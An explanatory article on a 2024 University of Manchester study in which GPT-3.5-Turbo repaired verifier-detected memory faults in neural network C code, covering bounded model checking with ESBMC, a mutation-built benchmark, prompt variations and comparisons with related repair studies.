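# Repairing neural network code with a language model and a formal verifier: the 2024 study by Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro

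## Memory faults in neural network code and how a verifier finds them

In *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (2024), Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro of the University of Manchester tested whether a large language model can repair memory faults in the C code that runs neural networks. They planted faults in the code of small networks, located them with the verifier ESBMC, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to fix the code. With the best settings, just under 18% of the programs compiled and passed ESBMC's memory checks after a single attempt, and repeated attempts raised that share to about 25%.

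ESBMC (the Efficient SMT-based Context-Bounded Model Checker) is a verifier, a program that tries to prove that code has a stated property for all inputs, or to find an input that violates it. Lucas Cordeiro, who still leads its development, created it as a doctoral researcher under Bernd Fischer at the University of Southampton and first presented it in 2009 as a checker for C code in embedded devices. In *ESBMC*, a survey of the tool's history, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) report that version 7.4, which the repair study used, came fourth overall among 30 verifiers at SV-COMP 2024, the main annual competition for such tools. That ranking comes from the competition's organisers, but much else in the survey comes from ESBMC's own developers. Cordeiro also co-founded a company that commercialises technology derived from the tool, which he and his co-authors disclose as a conflict of interest.

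### Good outputs and sound code

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as sensor readings, into another. Engineers usually train it in a Python library such as PyTorch. They can convert it to plain C to run it on a microcontroller. The C code stores the trained weights in arrays and uses loops to multiply and add them. The trained function may give bad outputs, or the C code may mishandle memory while computing the outputs.

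Whether the outputs are acceptable is a question about a reachability property, which here means a claim that all inputs in a given set X produce outputs in a given set Y:

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y

Charalambous and colleagues illustrate this with a Hopfield network, an old type of network that can restore a corrupted pattern. Suppose the correct pattern is a row of d ones, and noise can flip up to three of them to −1. Each flip lowers the sum of the row by 2, so X contains every row of d ones and minus ones whose sum is at least d − 6. Y contains only the row of all ones. If the property holds, the network always repairs the pattern. A more familiar case is adversarial robustness, the requirement that small changes to an image never alter the label a network gives it.

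A program is memory-safe if it never reads, writes or frees memory invalidly and never leaks it. Memory safety is independent of how accurate or robust a neural network is. For example, the C code for a network that has been proven robust can still read past the end of its weight array.

The second case can happen because most proofs about networks do not cover the code. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark that the repair study later expanded, points out that the most successful techniques abstract away finite precision and other implementation details. Such proofs cannot rule out an invalid memory access, which can make the network compute wrong results, expose sensitive data or corrupt the system it runs on.

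The results a network's code computes can also differ from the mathematics. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that many networks apply to intermediate values, which divides x by (|x| + 1). Mathematically, it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives the slightly smaller result of about 0.93749994.

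Charalambous and colleagues limited their repair experiment to memory safety, leaving out reachability. They reasoned that most real bugs are programming mistakes and that memory errors are the leading cause of software vulnerabilities.

### The four faults

C leaves the management of memory largely to the programmer. A program requests a block of memory with the function malloc, receives a pointer (the block's address), and should hand the block back with free when it no longer needs it. The study names four ways for this to go wrong:

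- A null pointer dereference occurs when a program follows a pointer whose value is NULL, meaning that it points at nothing. This often happens because malloc found no free memory and returned NULL, and the code used the result without checking.
- An out-of-bounds access is a read or write outside the block or array that the program meant to use, such as a read of the fifth element of a four-element array.
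- A double free is a second release of a block that the program has already released. It can corrupt the records that track which memory is in use.
- A memory leak occurs when a program never releases a block it has finished with. One leak may do no harm, but a device that leaks a little at every prediction will eventually run out.

To find these faults, ESBMC tracks whether each object is live, already freed or never allocated at every point in the program, according to its *memory model* page. Any access through a pointer to a freed object therefore counts as an error too, although the study does not list that fault separately. By default, ESBMC also checks what happens if malloc fails, which ordinary tests seldom do because malloc hardly ever fails on a developer's machine. Leak detection is off by default, but Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro switched it on.

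### Bounded model checking

ESBMC's basic method is bounded model checking, which means searching every execution of a program up to a fixed number of steps for a violation of a property. It does not do this by running the program many times. It translates the program into one large logical formula and passes the formula to a solver. Cordeiro, in *Building Trustworthy Software and AI Systems*, a set of lecture slides from 2024, breaks the translation down roughly as follows:

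1. Model the program as a set of states with transitions between them. A state consists of the current position in the program and the value of every variable.
2. Add the properties to check. Some are assertions that the programmer wrote, but the tool generates the memory checks itself.
3. Unroll the program up to the bound, so that a loop becomes a series of copies of its body, and strip out whatever cannot affect the result.
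4. Give each variable a new name whenever its value changes. The instruction i = i + 1 makes no sense as an equation, but i₂ = i₁ + 1 does.
5. Collect the equations that describe the program's behaviour (call them C) and the properties that should hold (call them P), and check whether C and "not P" can both be true.

The slides apply this to a program that writes to either a[i] or a[i+2] in the two-element array a. The programmer wrote a single assertion about the array's contents. ESBMC adds the requirement that every index be 0 or 1.

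The solver at the end is an SMT solver, for "satisfiability modulo theories". It looks for values that make a formula true, and it can reason directly about integers, arrays and floating-point numbers. Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A New Era in Software Security*, the paper that introduced the group's repair tool ESBMC-AI, give the formula for a bound k. Written out in full it is:

BMC(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

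Here s₁ to sₖ are successive states. I(s₁) requires s₁ to be a valid starting state, and each T requires the next state to follow from the previous one under the program's rules. φ is the safety property, so the last bracket requires at least one of the k states to violate it. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

If the formula is satisfiable, the program has a fault. The solver has found concrete values for a run that starts properly, obeys the program throughout and reaches a bad state within k steps. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such run exists, and the program is free of violations up to the bound. (Both readings assume that ESBMC itself models C correctly. Tihanyi and colleagues allow that implementation errors may exist.)

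An unsatisfiable result does not cover step k + 1, so in the incremental mode that the study used, ESBMC raises the bound and tries again. If it reaches a bound that no execution of the program exceeds, an unsatisfiable result proves that the property holds for every execution. For programs with no such limit, ESBMC also offers k-induction, which assumes that the property has held for k states in a row and tries to prove that it holds in the next.

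### A loop that runs one step too far

A tiny piece of a network shows the method at work. The code below should multiply four weights by four inputs and add up the results:

```c
float w[4], x[4];   /* four weights, four inputs */
float sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)
    sum += w[i] * x[i];
```

Array indices in C start at 0, so the valid indices are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The loop condition should be i < 4. With i <= 4, the loop runs a fifth time and reads w[4] and x[4], which do not exist. Charalambous and colleagues give this change, from < to <=, as an example of the faults they planted.

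To keep the formula short, count each pass through the loop as one step, and let the property φ be that i is less than 4. The weights and inputs can take any values and play no part in the fault. For four passes the formula is:

i₁ = 0 ∧ i₂ = i₁ + 1 ∧ i₃ = i₂ + 1 ∧ i₄ = i₃ + 1 ∧ (i₁ ≥ 4 ∨ i₂ ≥ 4 ∨ i₃ ≥ 4 ∨ i₄ ≥ 4)

At a bound of four, the equations give the index the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. None of these is 4 or more, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and a verifier that stopped here would find no error. At a bound of five, the formula gains the equation i₅ = i₄ + 1 and another failure condition, i₅ ≥ 4. The loop condition permits the fifth pass and i₅ equals 4, so the formula is satisfiable. If the loop condition is corrected to i < 4, the loop never makes a fifth pass, so checking four passes without finding an error covers every possible execution.

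ESBMC uses the solver's values to build a counterexample, which is the sequence of program states, with concrete values, that leads to the violation. For this loop it would show the index rising from 0 to 4, with arbitrary numbers for the weights and inputs, and then the failed check. The documentation of CBMC, a verifier that shares its origins with ESBMC, includes a trace of nearly the same fault in a two-element array. The program stores arbitrary numbers in both elements, the index reaches 2, and the trace ends with the file, the line and a message that the index has exceeded the array's upper bound. Those last lines are the violated-property report, which names the error and its location. A language model repairing the code can receive either this short report or the full counterexample.

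An ordinary test could easily miss the extra pass. C does not check array bounds at run time, so the fifth read may return whatever lies next in memory, which the loop then adds to the sum. Developers can compile their code with a sanitizer, a tool that detects invalid accesses as the program runs. A sanitizer would catch this fault at once because it occurs in every run. It is less reliable for faults that only certain inputs trigger, since it checks only the paths that a test executes. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compared C++ code written by AI systems and by people, found very little overlap between the programs that the two kinds of tool flagged (0.07, where 1 means complete agreement), so neither is a straightforward substitute for the other.

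### Why add a language model

ESBMC can find the bad loop, but someone still has to read the counterexample and change the code. Real counterexamples are much longer than the one above. Dantas and colleagues write that a trace can span hundreds of steps and is "effectively opaque" to a software engineer without training in formal methods.

Language models, by contrast, read and write code fluently but do not guarantee that it is correct. In the 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues restate the group's argument for combining the two, with the model proposing a repair and the verifier checking it. They say that a model alone produces repairs that pass tests but fail formal checks, while a verifier alone finds bugs but does not fix them.

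In a small demonstration by Tihanyi and colleagues, a program cubes 77 to get 456,533 and then squares the result, which gives 208,422,380,089. An ordinary C integer holds values only up to 2,147,483,647. GPT-3.5 slightly miscalculated the square as 208,598,234,889, which the researchers accept as correct, and answered that it would fit. After they gave the model ESBMC's report of an overflow on line 4, along with the trace, it switched to a larger integer type, and ESBMC passed the new version.

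This is one hand-picked case, and it depends on a weakness in arithmetic that the authors expected better models to overcome on examples this simple. The stronger argument is that an independent check gives a reason to accept a model's code, however capable the model is. Some quantitative support comes from a related task, proving properties of programs rather than repairing them. Dantas and colleagues cite Lemur, a 2023 system in which a language model suggests intermediate steps for a proof and a verifier checks them. Lemur solved 107 verification problems from the SV-COMP collection, against 68 for ESBMC alone, and 25 of 47 hard ones, against one for ESBMC.

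The check also covers only the property that ESBMC examines. If a model changed the loop condition above to i < 3, every memory access would be valid and ESBMC would report no fault, but the code would skip the fourth weight.

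## Building and labelling a set of faulty programs

Charalambous and colleagues needed many examples of faulty neural network code to measure how often a language model can repair memory faults. Existing collections held only a few hundred programs, which they considered too few for statistically significant results. They therefore made small automatic changes to the programs in their group's own benchmark and ran ESBMC to find out which of the changed programs had memory faults.

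### The original programs

The group had released the benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 1.0, in 2023 to test verifiers. It has 607 tasks, each pairing C code with a reachability property (a claim about the code's outputs). Manino and colleagues established in advance whether each property holds so they could check the verifiers' answers.

They chose plain C because the usual machine learning libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, mix several programming languages and rely on an interpreter, which makes them easy to test but hard to verify. With C code written for microcontrollers, the network's full source is available. Manino and his co-authors produced this code with two existing converters: onnx2c, for networks in the common file format ONNX, and keras2c, for models built in the Python library Keras.

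The repair study used 505 programs from the benchmark, covering four types of network:

- 79 programs contain Hopfield networks, which take 4 to 64 inputs and pass them through the same layer up to four times.
- 97 contain polynomial approximation networks. These take one number and return another, imitating a fourth-degree polynomial that stands in for the behaviour of an electrical component.
- 34 contain probability density networks, which estimate how a moving system is likely to evolve. One of the systems is a ground-collision avoidance system for F-16 aircraft.
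- 295 contain reinforcement learning networks, which control something, such as a cart balancing a pole or a lunar lander during docking.

The Hopfield and polynomial code came from keras2c, and the rest came from onnx2c. Many of the programs share a network, because the benchmark has a separate program for each property. For example, the 295 reinforcement learning programs test different properties of three networks.

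### From 505 programs to 81,129

A mutation is a small automatic change to a program, such as replacing one comparison operator with another. Programmers normally use mutations to check their tests. If the tests still pass after a mutation has broken the program, the tests don't detect that fault. Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro used Mull, a tool built for this kind of checking, to create faults for a language model to repair.

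Mull, which Denisov and Pankevich (2019) introduced in *Mull it over*, does not edit the C text directly. It changes the program's LLVM IR, an intermediate form that a compiler produces on the way from source code to machine code. It then recompiles only the fragments that changed, which saves time when there are many mutations to make. The study's pipeline worked as follows:

1. A compiler plugin inserts every permitted mutation into the program, each behind a switch that can turn it on separately.
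2. Mull saves each mutation as a patch file, which records the change to the source code.
3. A second tool applies each patch to a fresh copy of the original, so every mutation yields its own program.
4. The researchers remove the original assertions and the assumptions about inputs, so that ESBMC looks only for memory faults.
5. ESBMC checks each program for up to 300 seconds and labels it safe, unsafe or, if time runs out, unknown.

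In the paper's notation, Mull takes a program f and a list c of permitted mutations and produces a set of patches, y = m(f, c). Applying patch x gives the new program f′ = d(f, yₓ). The 505 originals grew into 81,129 programs this way, or about 160 for each original. (The paper gives the factor as about 80, which does not match its own totals.)

The labels are necessary because many mutations don't cause memory errors. In the four-weight loop from the previous section, changing `i < 4` to `i <= 4` causes an out-of-bounds read. Changing the addition to a subtraction would make the result wrong, but every memory access would still be valid, so the correct label would be "safe".

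To label the programs, the researchers had ESBMC raise its bound two steps at a time, limiting only the running time. They also switched on interval analysis, which computes the smallest and largest values each variable can have at each point in the program. ESBMC uses these ranges to simplify conditions that are always true or always false (Menezes, Aldughaim and colleagues, 2023, *ESBMC v7.4*).

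### What the labels show

The published labels cover 25,952 of the 81,129 mutated programs, or 32%. The paper does not explain why the rest are left out, but computing time may be the reason. Checking every program one after another would take about 282 days if each took the full five minutes, and the researchers had six machines.

ESBMC reached a verdict more often on some types of network than on others. It labelled far more of the probability density and reinforcement learning programs as safe or unsafe than as unknown. The Hopfield programs had the smallest share of safe labels. Charalambous and colleagues suggest that this is because Hopfield networks are recurrent, feeding their output back through the same layer, which gives ESBMC more loops to unroll.

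The times followed a different pattern, with ESBMC reaching its verdicts much faster on average for Hopfield and polynomial programs than for the other two types. The researchers suspect that the converter makes the difference, because keras2c generated the programs that were faster to check and onnx2c the slower ones, but they say they need more data. ESBMC may settle a Hopfield program either quickly or not at all, which would fit both patterns.

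A program labelled unknown cannot serve as a repair task, because ESBMC has no fault to report to the language model. The repair tasks therefore include only programs that ESBMC could label unsafe within five minutes, and repair rates might differ on harder code. An unsafe label also applies to the whole program, so it does not prove that the mutation caused the fault. The original program could already have had one, and the published labels cover only mutated programs.

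### How realistic the faults are

The main advantage of mutation is that it can produce tens of thousands of faulty programs, which nobody could write by hand in a reasonable time. The researchers also know exactly what changed in each program.

They also argue that this code is unlikely to be in a language model's training data. NeuroCodeBench only became public in late 2023, so most models of the time had probably not been trained on it. They add that mutation makes the programs look very different from any software in the training data. This claim is weak, since a mutated program differs from its original by only a few characters. A model that had memorized the original could repair the fault by reproducing it. The keras2c converter had also been public since at least 2021, so the training data may have included the library routines that the Hopfield and polynomial programs share.

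The set is also less varied than its size suggests. The researchers acknowledge that removing the assertions may leave some duplicates. There could be many, because two programs that run the same network and differ only in the property they test become nearly or exactly identical, and their mutations then match too. If Mull mutated code inside an assertion, removing the assertion would also remove the mutation.

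The most serious weakness is that all the faults were planted. A programmer can type <= instead of < by mistake, but other memory faults are omissions. When a programmer forgets to free a block, or to check whether malloc returned NULL, the repair usually needs a new line rather than a corrected character. A model could be good at reversing small mutations but poor at adding missing code, or the other way round, and the study has no way to detect this.

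### How far to trust ESBMC's verdicts

ESBMC labels the programs at the start and checks the repairs at the end, so its errors can distort the results at both stages. If it wrongly reports a fault, the model has to repair code that is not broken. If it wrongly reports that a program is safe, the study may count a failed repair as a success.

Charalambous and colleagues conclude that verifiers find memory faults in neural network code "relatively easily" and can therefore serve as oracles (sources of correct answers). Their evidence is that ESBMC often reached a verdict in time, but they had no independent labels to show the verdicts were right.

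When Manino and colleagues ran six leading verifiers, including ESBMC, on NeuroCodeBench 1.0 in 2023, all of them gave many incorrect verdicts relative to the number of correct ones. A likely cause was poor support for C's mathematical library, which networks use for functions such as the exponential. A verifier with no definition of a function may treat it as able to return any value, and then report a violation that could never occur. Menezes and colleagues addressed this in ESBMC 7.4, the version used in the repair study, by adding working definitions of many common functions. ESBMC then returned no incorrect verdicts on the benchmark.

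The larger NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which Manino and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a harder test. It has 912 tasks, 450 with a property that holds and 462 with one that fails. They range from single mathematical functions and network layers to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For many tasks, the researchers either designed the network so that the answer was certain or tried every possible 32-bit input. They gave eight verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per task:

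| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers were correct on 11% of tasks and incorrect on 3%. ESBMC made no mistakes, but it left 82% of the tasks undecided.

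Manino and his co-authors disclose that they all help develop ESBMC. They say they treated it as an external tool and did not change it for the comparison. However, its developers had already corrected it in response to NeuroCodeBench 1.0, which supplied about two thirds of the tasks in version 2.0. Developers of the other tools had the same opportunity, because SV-COMP 2024 included version 1.0.

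How much those corrections mattered becomes clear from older copies of ESBMC. The researchers took the version entered in each year's competition and ran it on NeuroCodeBench 2.0:

| Competition year | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 | 176 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 | 181 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 | 671 |
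| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 798 |

The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 incorrect verdicts, and 38% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong. Manino and colleagues traced the surge in "safe" verdicts to a mistake in the tool's implementation of k-induction, its method for proofs without a bound. The developers found the mistake only after NeuroCodeBench 1.0 came out. The 2024 version gave no incorrect verdicts.

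That is reassuring for the repair study, which used the 2024 version in a mode that does not rely on k-induction. The 2025 version solved more tasks but wrongly declared ten programs safe, and the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 tasks. The 2024 version also made mistakes when the researchers added an outside library's definitions of the mathematical functions to the tasks, reporting three violations that did not exist.

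### Why memory checks are easier

ESBMC was inconclusive on many NeuroCodeBench 2.0 tasks, which may seem to conflict with its success at labelling mutated programs. The contrast is sharpest for the four types of network in the repair study, where ESBMC solved only six of the benchmark's 507 tasks, all of them polynomial approximations.

The two results are compatible because the tasks in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 test reachability, which is usually much harder to check than memory safety. To prove a property of a network's output, a solver has to account for the floating-point arithmetic in every layer. Checking that an array access is valid normally requires only the array's size and the index, as in the four-weight loop, so ESBMC can leave most of the arithmetic out of the formula.

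For the same reason, the benchmark is little help in measuring how many memory faults ESBMC misses. The competition's rules require these tasks to be free of invalid reads and writes, so a verifier has none to find. The nearest evidence is from ordinary C code. Menezes and colleagues report that in one class of memory leak tasks, ESBMC 7.4 correctly identified 70 of 153 violations and gave no incorrect verdicts. It left the other 83 undecided rather than declaring those programs safe.

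The memory safety results of SV-COMP (2026) are a more independent check on ESBMC, though they cover a later version. ESBMC scored 3,309 points out of 6,529, while the winner, Symbiotic, scored 4,738. ESBMC scored 4,641 out of 4,709 on Juliet, by far the largest group of programs, but only 53 out of 406 on programs that centre on arrays, where UAutomizer scored 356.

The array score is probably the most relevant to neural networks, whose code consists largely of loops over arrays. Under the scoring rules in *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024), a verifier earns one point for a confirmed violation and two for a confirmed proof of safety. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for wrongly calling a program safe, while an undecided task scores zero. ESBMC's total of 53 could therefore reflect many undecided tasks and no wrong answers, or a larger number of correct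 answers offset by a few wrong ones.

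## Asking the model for one repair

Once ESBMC had labelled the mutated programs, Charalambous and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to repair 100 of them, chosen at random. In this first experiment the model had one attempt with each prompt. The researchers varied the prompts to find out which information and instructions helped.

### The 144 prompts

GPT-3.5-Turbo could take in at most 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many of the programs were too long to fit. The researchers tried two ways around the limit:

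- In the contextual setting, the model saw as much code around the reported line as would fit. About 90% of the lines came from before the reported line and 10% from after it.
- In the one-line setting, the model saw only the line where ESBMC reported the fault. The researchers reasoned that changing this line is often enough to fix a fault such as an out-of-bounds access.

In both settings, the model's answer, called a patch, replaced the code that it had seen.

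The prompts also differed in how much of ESBMC's output about the fault they included. Some had none, while others had either the full counterexample or only the short violated-property report, placed before or after the code.

Most prompts were either "simple" prompts, which briefly asked the model to fix the code, or "persona" prompts, which also gave it a role. The six roles were a programmer with a million years of experience, a senior software engineer, an automated code repair tool, an AI that specialises in repairing C programs and, as controls, the smartest human in the universe and a dog.

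For comparison, the researchers included an older prompt from ESBMC-AI, the group's repair tool. This prompt states that ESBMC is always correct and instructs the model to check every memory allocation for NULL and return the complete source code.

The combinations add up as follows:

- Without ESBMC's output: (2 simple + 2 persona × 6 roles) × 2 code settings = 28 prompts
- With ESBMC's output: (1 older + 4 simple + 4 persona × 6 roles) × 2 output lengths × 2 code settings = 116 prompts

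That makes 144 prompts, each run on 100 programs, for a total of 14,400 runs. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 at the default temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so the same prompt could produce a different patch on another run.

### More code, fewer repairs

The researchers judged the patches on four measures. The percentages below are the lowest and highest averages for any type of prompt or role:

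| Question | Test | Contextual | One-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it C code? | Score from the language detector in Visual Studio | Higher | Lower |
| Does it match the input? | Characters in common, ignoring spaces | Poor match | Better match |
| Does it compile? | Put the patch into the program and compile it | 0–2.16% | 16.91–63.0% |
| Does it verify? | Run ESBMC on the result | 0–2.16% | 0–10.5% |

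The detector is unreliable on short snippets, so the lower language scores for single lines are not a concern. The poor match in the contextual setting is more serious. The mutations are small, so a good patch should leave almost all of the code unchanged. GPT-3.5-Turbo often returned only a few lines around the fault, and the rest of the code it was given was lost from the program.

This explains why so few contextual patches compiled. Every one that did compile also passed ESBMC's checks, so the results mainly show the model's failure to copy long code, and we can learn little from them about whether it understood the faults. Charalambous and colleagues did not test a prompt that included the surrounding code but asked for only the changed line, though they suggest using program analysis to choose which lines to show.

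The one-line setting avoids the copying problem but can leave the mistake out of the prompt. In the four-weight loop from the first section, the error is the `<=` in the `for` line, but the invalid read happens on the line below, `sum += w[i] * x[i];`. A model given only that line cannot correct the comparison. It could still add a check that `i` is less than 4 if the rest of the prompt shows that the arrays have four elements.

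### The best prompt and the dog

The model repaired about 18% of the programs with the best one-line prompt, compared with 4% with the best contextual prompts. The one-line prompt put the full counterexample before the code, gave the model the role of an automated code repair tool, and instructed it to output only the corrected code.

The score of 18 comes from only 100 programs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 27%. The score is also likely to be too high, because the researchers picked the best of many prompts after seeing the results. The 28 one-line prompts that placed ESBMC's output before the code averaged 9.57%. If all 28 had a true success rate of 10% and their results were independent, the best of them would have about a one in four chance of scoring 18 or more. A fair estimate would require running the best-scoring prompt on new programs.

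The averages for the one-line setting show how little a plausible role mattered. (The paper numbers the roles in its results, and the table assumes that the numbers follow the order of its list.)

| Prompt | Compiled | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Older ESBMC-AI prompt | 63.0% | 0% |
| Simple | 16.91% | 4.25% |
| Programmer with a million years of experience | 61.25% | 5.50% |
| Senior software engineer | 61.41% | 5.83% |
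| Automated code repair tool | 31.8% | 6.75% |
| AI that specialises in C repair | 56.3% | 8.25% |
| Smartest human in the universe | 38.9% | 10.3% |
| Dog | 52.0% | 10.5% |

The two control roles had the highest averages, and "Dog" also tied for the best contextual result. Charalambous and colleagues conclude that giving the model a role helps but that the choice of role does not seem to matter. The first claim is doubtful because the persona prompts differed from the simple ones in other ways. For example, half of the persona prompts but none of the simple ones told the model to output only code. That instruction alone could have made more patches compile.

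Compilation is a poor guide to whether a repair succeeded. The older prompt's one-line patches compiled more often than any others, but none passed ESBMC's checks. A patch that barely changes the line will usually compile, but it won't remove the fault.

### Did ESBMC's output help?

Charalambous and colleagues write that feedback from the verifier "makes the performance worse". Their own figures support this for compilation but not for repair:

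| ESBMC's output | One-line: compiled | One-line: verified | Contextual: verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 54.9% | 5.32% | 0.14% |
| Before the code | 41.7% | 9.57% | 1.32% |
| After the code | 40.0% | 7.10% | 1.82% |

In the one-line setting, fewer patches compiled when the prompt included ESBMC's output. Of those that compiled, about 23% passed ESBMC's checks when the feedback came before the code, compared with about 10% without feedback. In the contextual setting, more patches compiled with feedback, and a larger share of those passed the checks, although repairs were rare throughout.

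One likely reason is that ESBMC's report can supply information missing from a single line. For an array fault, the report may give the limit that the index must stay below, which the model would need in the four-weight loop.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the two groups of prompts also differ in other ways. Some of the simple prompts without feedback said only that the code "might" contain a vulnerability, while some of those with feedback said that it did. The older prompt exists only in a version with feedback after the code. If the researchers counted it in that group, its lack of one-line repairs lowered the group's average.

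The researchers also repeated the experiment without the backticks that usually mark where code begins and ends. In the one-line setting, prompts with feedback before the code again did best, with 7.67% of patches verified against 5.21% without feedback. Feedback after the code gave no advantage this time, at 5.10%. The contextual figures were identical to the originals in every column. That would be very unlikely at a temperature of 1.0, so the paper may have reprinted the earlier results.

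Overall, the evidence favours including ESBMC's output, preferably before the code, but it does not favour including all of it. The researchers found no significant difference between the full counterexample and the short report, which takes up far less of the model's limited input.

### Much higher rates on ordinary C code

The group had reported far better results on ordinary C programs. In the version of their ESBMC-AI study presented in 2025, Tihanyi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, to repair C programs from FormAI, a collection written by language models. ESBMC found faults in 31,801 of the 50,000 programs they selected. The researchers then examined repairs to 1,337 programs whose faults were of eight common types.

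GPT-4o received the program, ESBMC's output and a prompt that experts had written for that type of fault. ESBMC checked each patch for up to 10 seconds with a loop bound of 1, and at least three people with software engineering experience reviewed it. After one attempt, the results were:

| Fault | Programs | Passed ESBMC | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 95.60% |
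| Buffer overflow when reading a file (`fscanf`) | 241 | 220 | 91.29% |
| Buffer overflow when reading input (`scanf`) | 175 | 160 | 90.40% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86.47% |
| Null pointer dereference | 229 | 184 | 80.35% |
| Overflow in an addition | 73 | 52 | 70.27% |
| Forgotten memory, such as leaks | 187 | 91 | 48.66% |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41.03% |

In total, 1,044 of the 1,337 patched programs passed, or 78%. Two of the published rates differ slightly from those given by the counts, which are 91.43% (160 of 175) and 71.23% (52 of 73). Tihanyi and colleagues swapped the rates for upper and lower array bounds in the text of an earlier version of the paper, but the tables in both versions show that upper bounds were harder to repair.

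Lower-bound array faults typically arose when a program read an empty line and then tried to access the character before its start, which an `if` statement fixes. To fix an upper-bound fault, the model had to work out the right limit, and it often just added one to the existing limit. In one example, ESBMC first reported that an index had to be less than 80. After the patch, it reported the same error with a limit of 81.

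Tihanyi and colleagues also claim that language models repair about 31–37% of faults without ESBMC's counterexamples and traces, against 80–90% with them. This would be strong evidence that this feedback helps, but the paper does not describe the experiment or report the number of programs, the model, the prompt or the mix of faults. The 80–90% range also summarizes the table poorly, since three of the eight rates are below 80% and two are above 91%.

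The paper supports the claim with a single example. A function named MD5, after a well-known method for scrambling data, contains an arithmetic overflow. Without ESBMC's output, the model missed the overflow after ten attempts and kept warning about the weaknesses of MD5, which the code did not use. The example shows that feedback can redirect a model misled by a function's name, but not how often this happens.

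Another figure attributed to this study appears to be a mistake. In their 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues cite the study for a repair rate of about 41% on deadlocks and data races, which are faults in programs that do several things at once. The study has no such categories, and its only repair rate near 41% is for upper array bounds, so they probably attached that number to the wrong faults. In a caption elsewhere in the survey, they acknowledge that the study gives no rates for concurrency faults.

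### Why the two studies differ so much

The best prompt for neural network code succeeded about 18% of the time, compared with 78% across the ordinary C programs. GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the older model could do well on short code. In the 2023 version of the ESBMC-AI study, by Charalambous, Tihanyi and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo repaired 16 of 20 buffer overflows and 14 of 20 faults involving invalid pointers or array bounds in programs of 20 to 50 lines. These samples were small, and some of the programs needed up to three attempts.

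Code length is probably more important. The programs in the 2025 study averaged about 75 to 80 lines, so the model could see and return a whole program. For the longer neural network programs, the choice was between a long extract that GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to copy and a single line that often left out the cause of the fault.

The types of fault must also have mattered. Many of the successful repairs in the 2025 study needed only a standard check, such as whether a pointer was NULL or a divisor was zero. Changing `<` to `<=`, as in the four-weight loop, produces an upper-bound fault, and even GPT-4o repaired only 41% of faults of that type. That rate is a fairer comparison for the neural network study than 78%.

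The prompts also differed: the neural network study used the same wording for every type of fault, while Tihanyi and colleagues used specialised prompts. They warn that a general prompt would be much less accurate, though they give no figures. No experiment changed one of these factors while holding the others constant, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Feedback and newer evidence

GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, and its results may not predict how newer models use feedback. The closest recent study of C code, *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026), also tested older models, the freely available Llama 3, Gemma 7B and Mixtral. The models were very poor at detecting faults in C code on their own. When they received reports from Infer, a tool that looks for faults without running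 the program, they fixed 89% of the safety problems. This result is encouraging for feedback, but the 89% figure alone does not show how much the reports helped.

To isolate the effect of feedback, a study has to compare a second attempt that uses real feedback with one that doesn't. Such comparisons have had mixed results. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of mathematical theorem proving, summarises several of them. In one, models repaired code better with real feedback than with generic facts in the same format, but the experiment did not show that repair was better than starting again. Another found no confirmed benefit from the content of the feedback.

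The benefit seems to depend on the task. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), models wrote rules for systems that must adapt to uncertain conditions. Verifier feedback raised the share of test cases with a verified plan by about 14 percentage points compared with independent fresh starts. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on more predictable tasks, where fresh starts did just as well.

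*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a newer experiment on how much detail to give, in which a model corrected its answers to questions about what a machine must do. The share of correct answers was 18.5 percentage points higher when the feedback included a concrete counterexample as well as the names of the violated requirements than when it included the names alone. In the neural network study, by contrast, full counterexamples did no better than short reports.

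The form of the counterexample may account for the difference. ESBMC's traces for neural network code are very long, and most of their steps have little to do with the fault. *ExVerus* (2026), a paper on repairing proofs about Rust programs, argues that ordinary verifier messages are often too vague to reveal the cause of a failure, so its system gives the model counterexamples in terms of the original source code. A short counterexample of that kind, showing only the index and the size of the array, might help with neural network code where the full trace did not.

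## Repeated attempts and judging whether a repair is right

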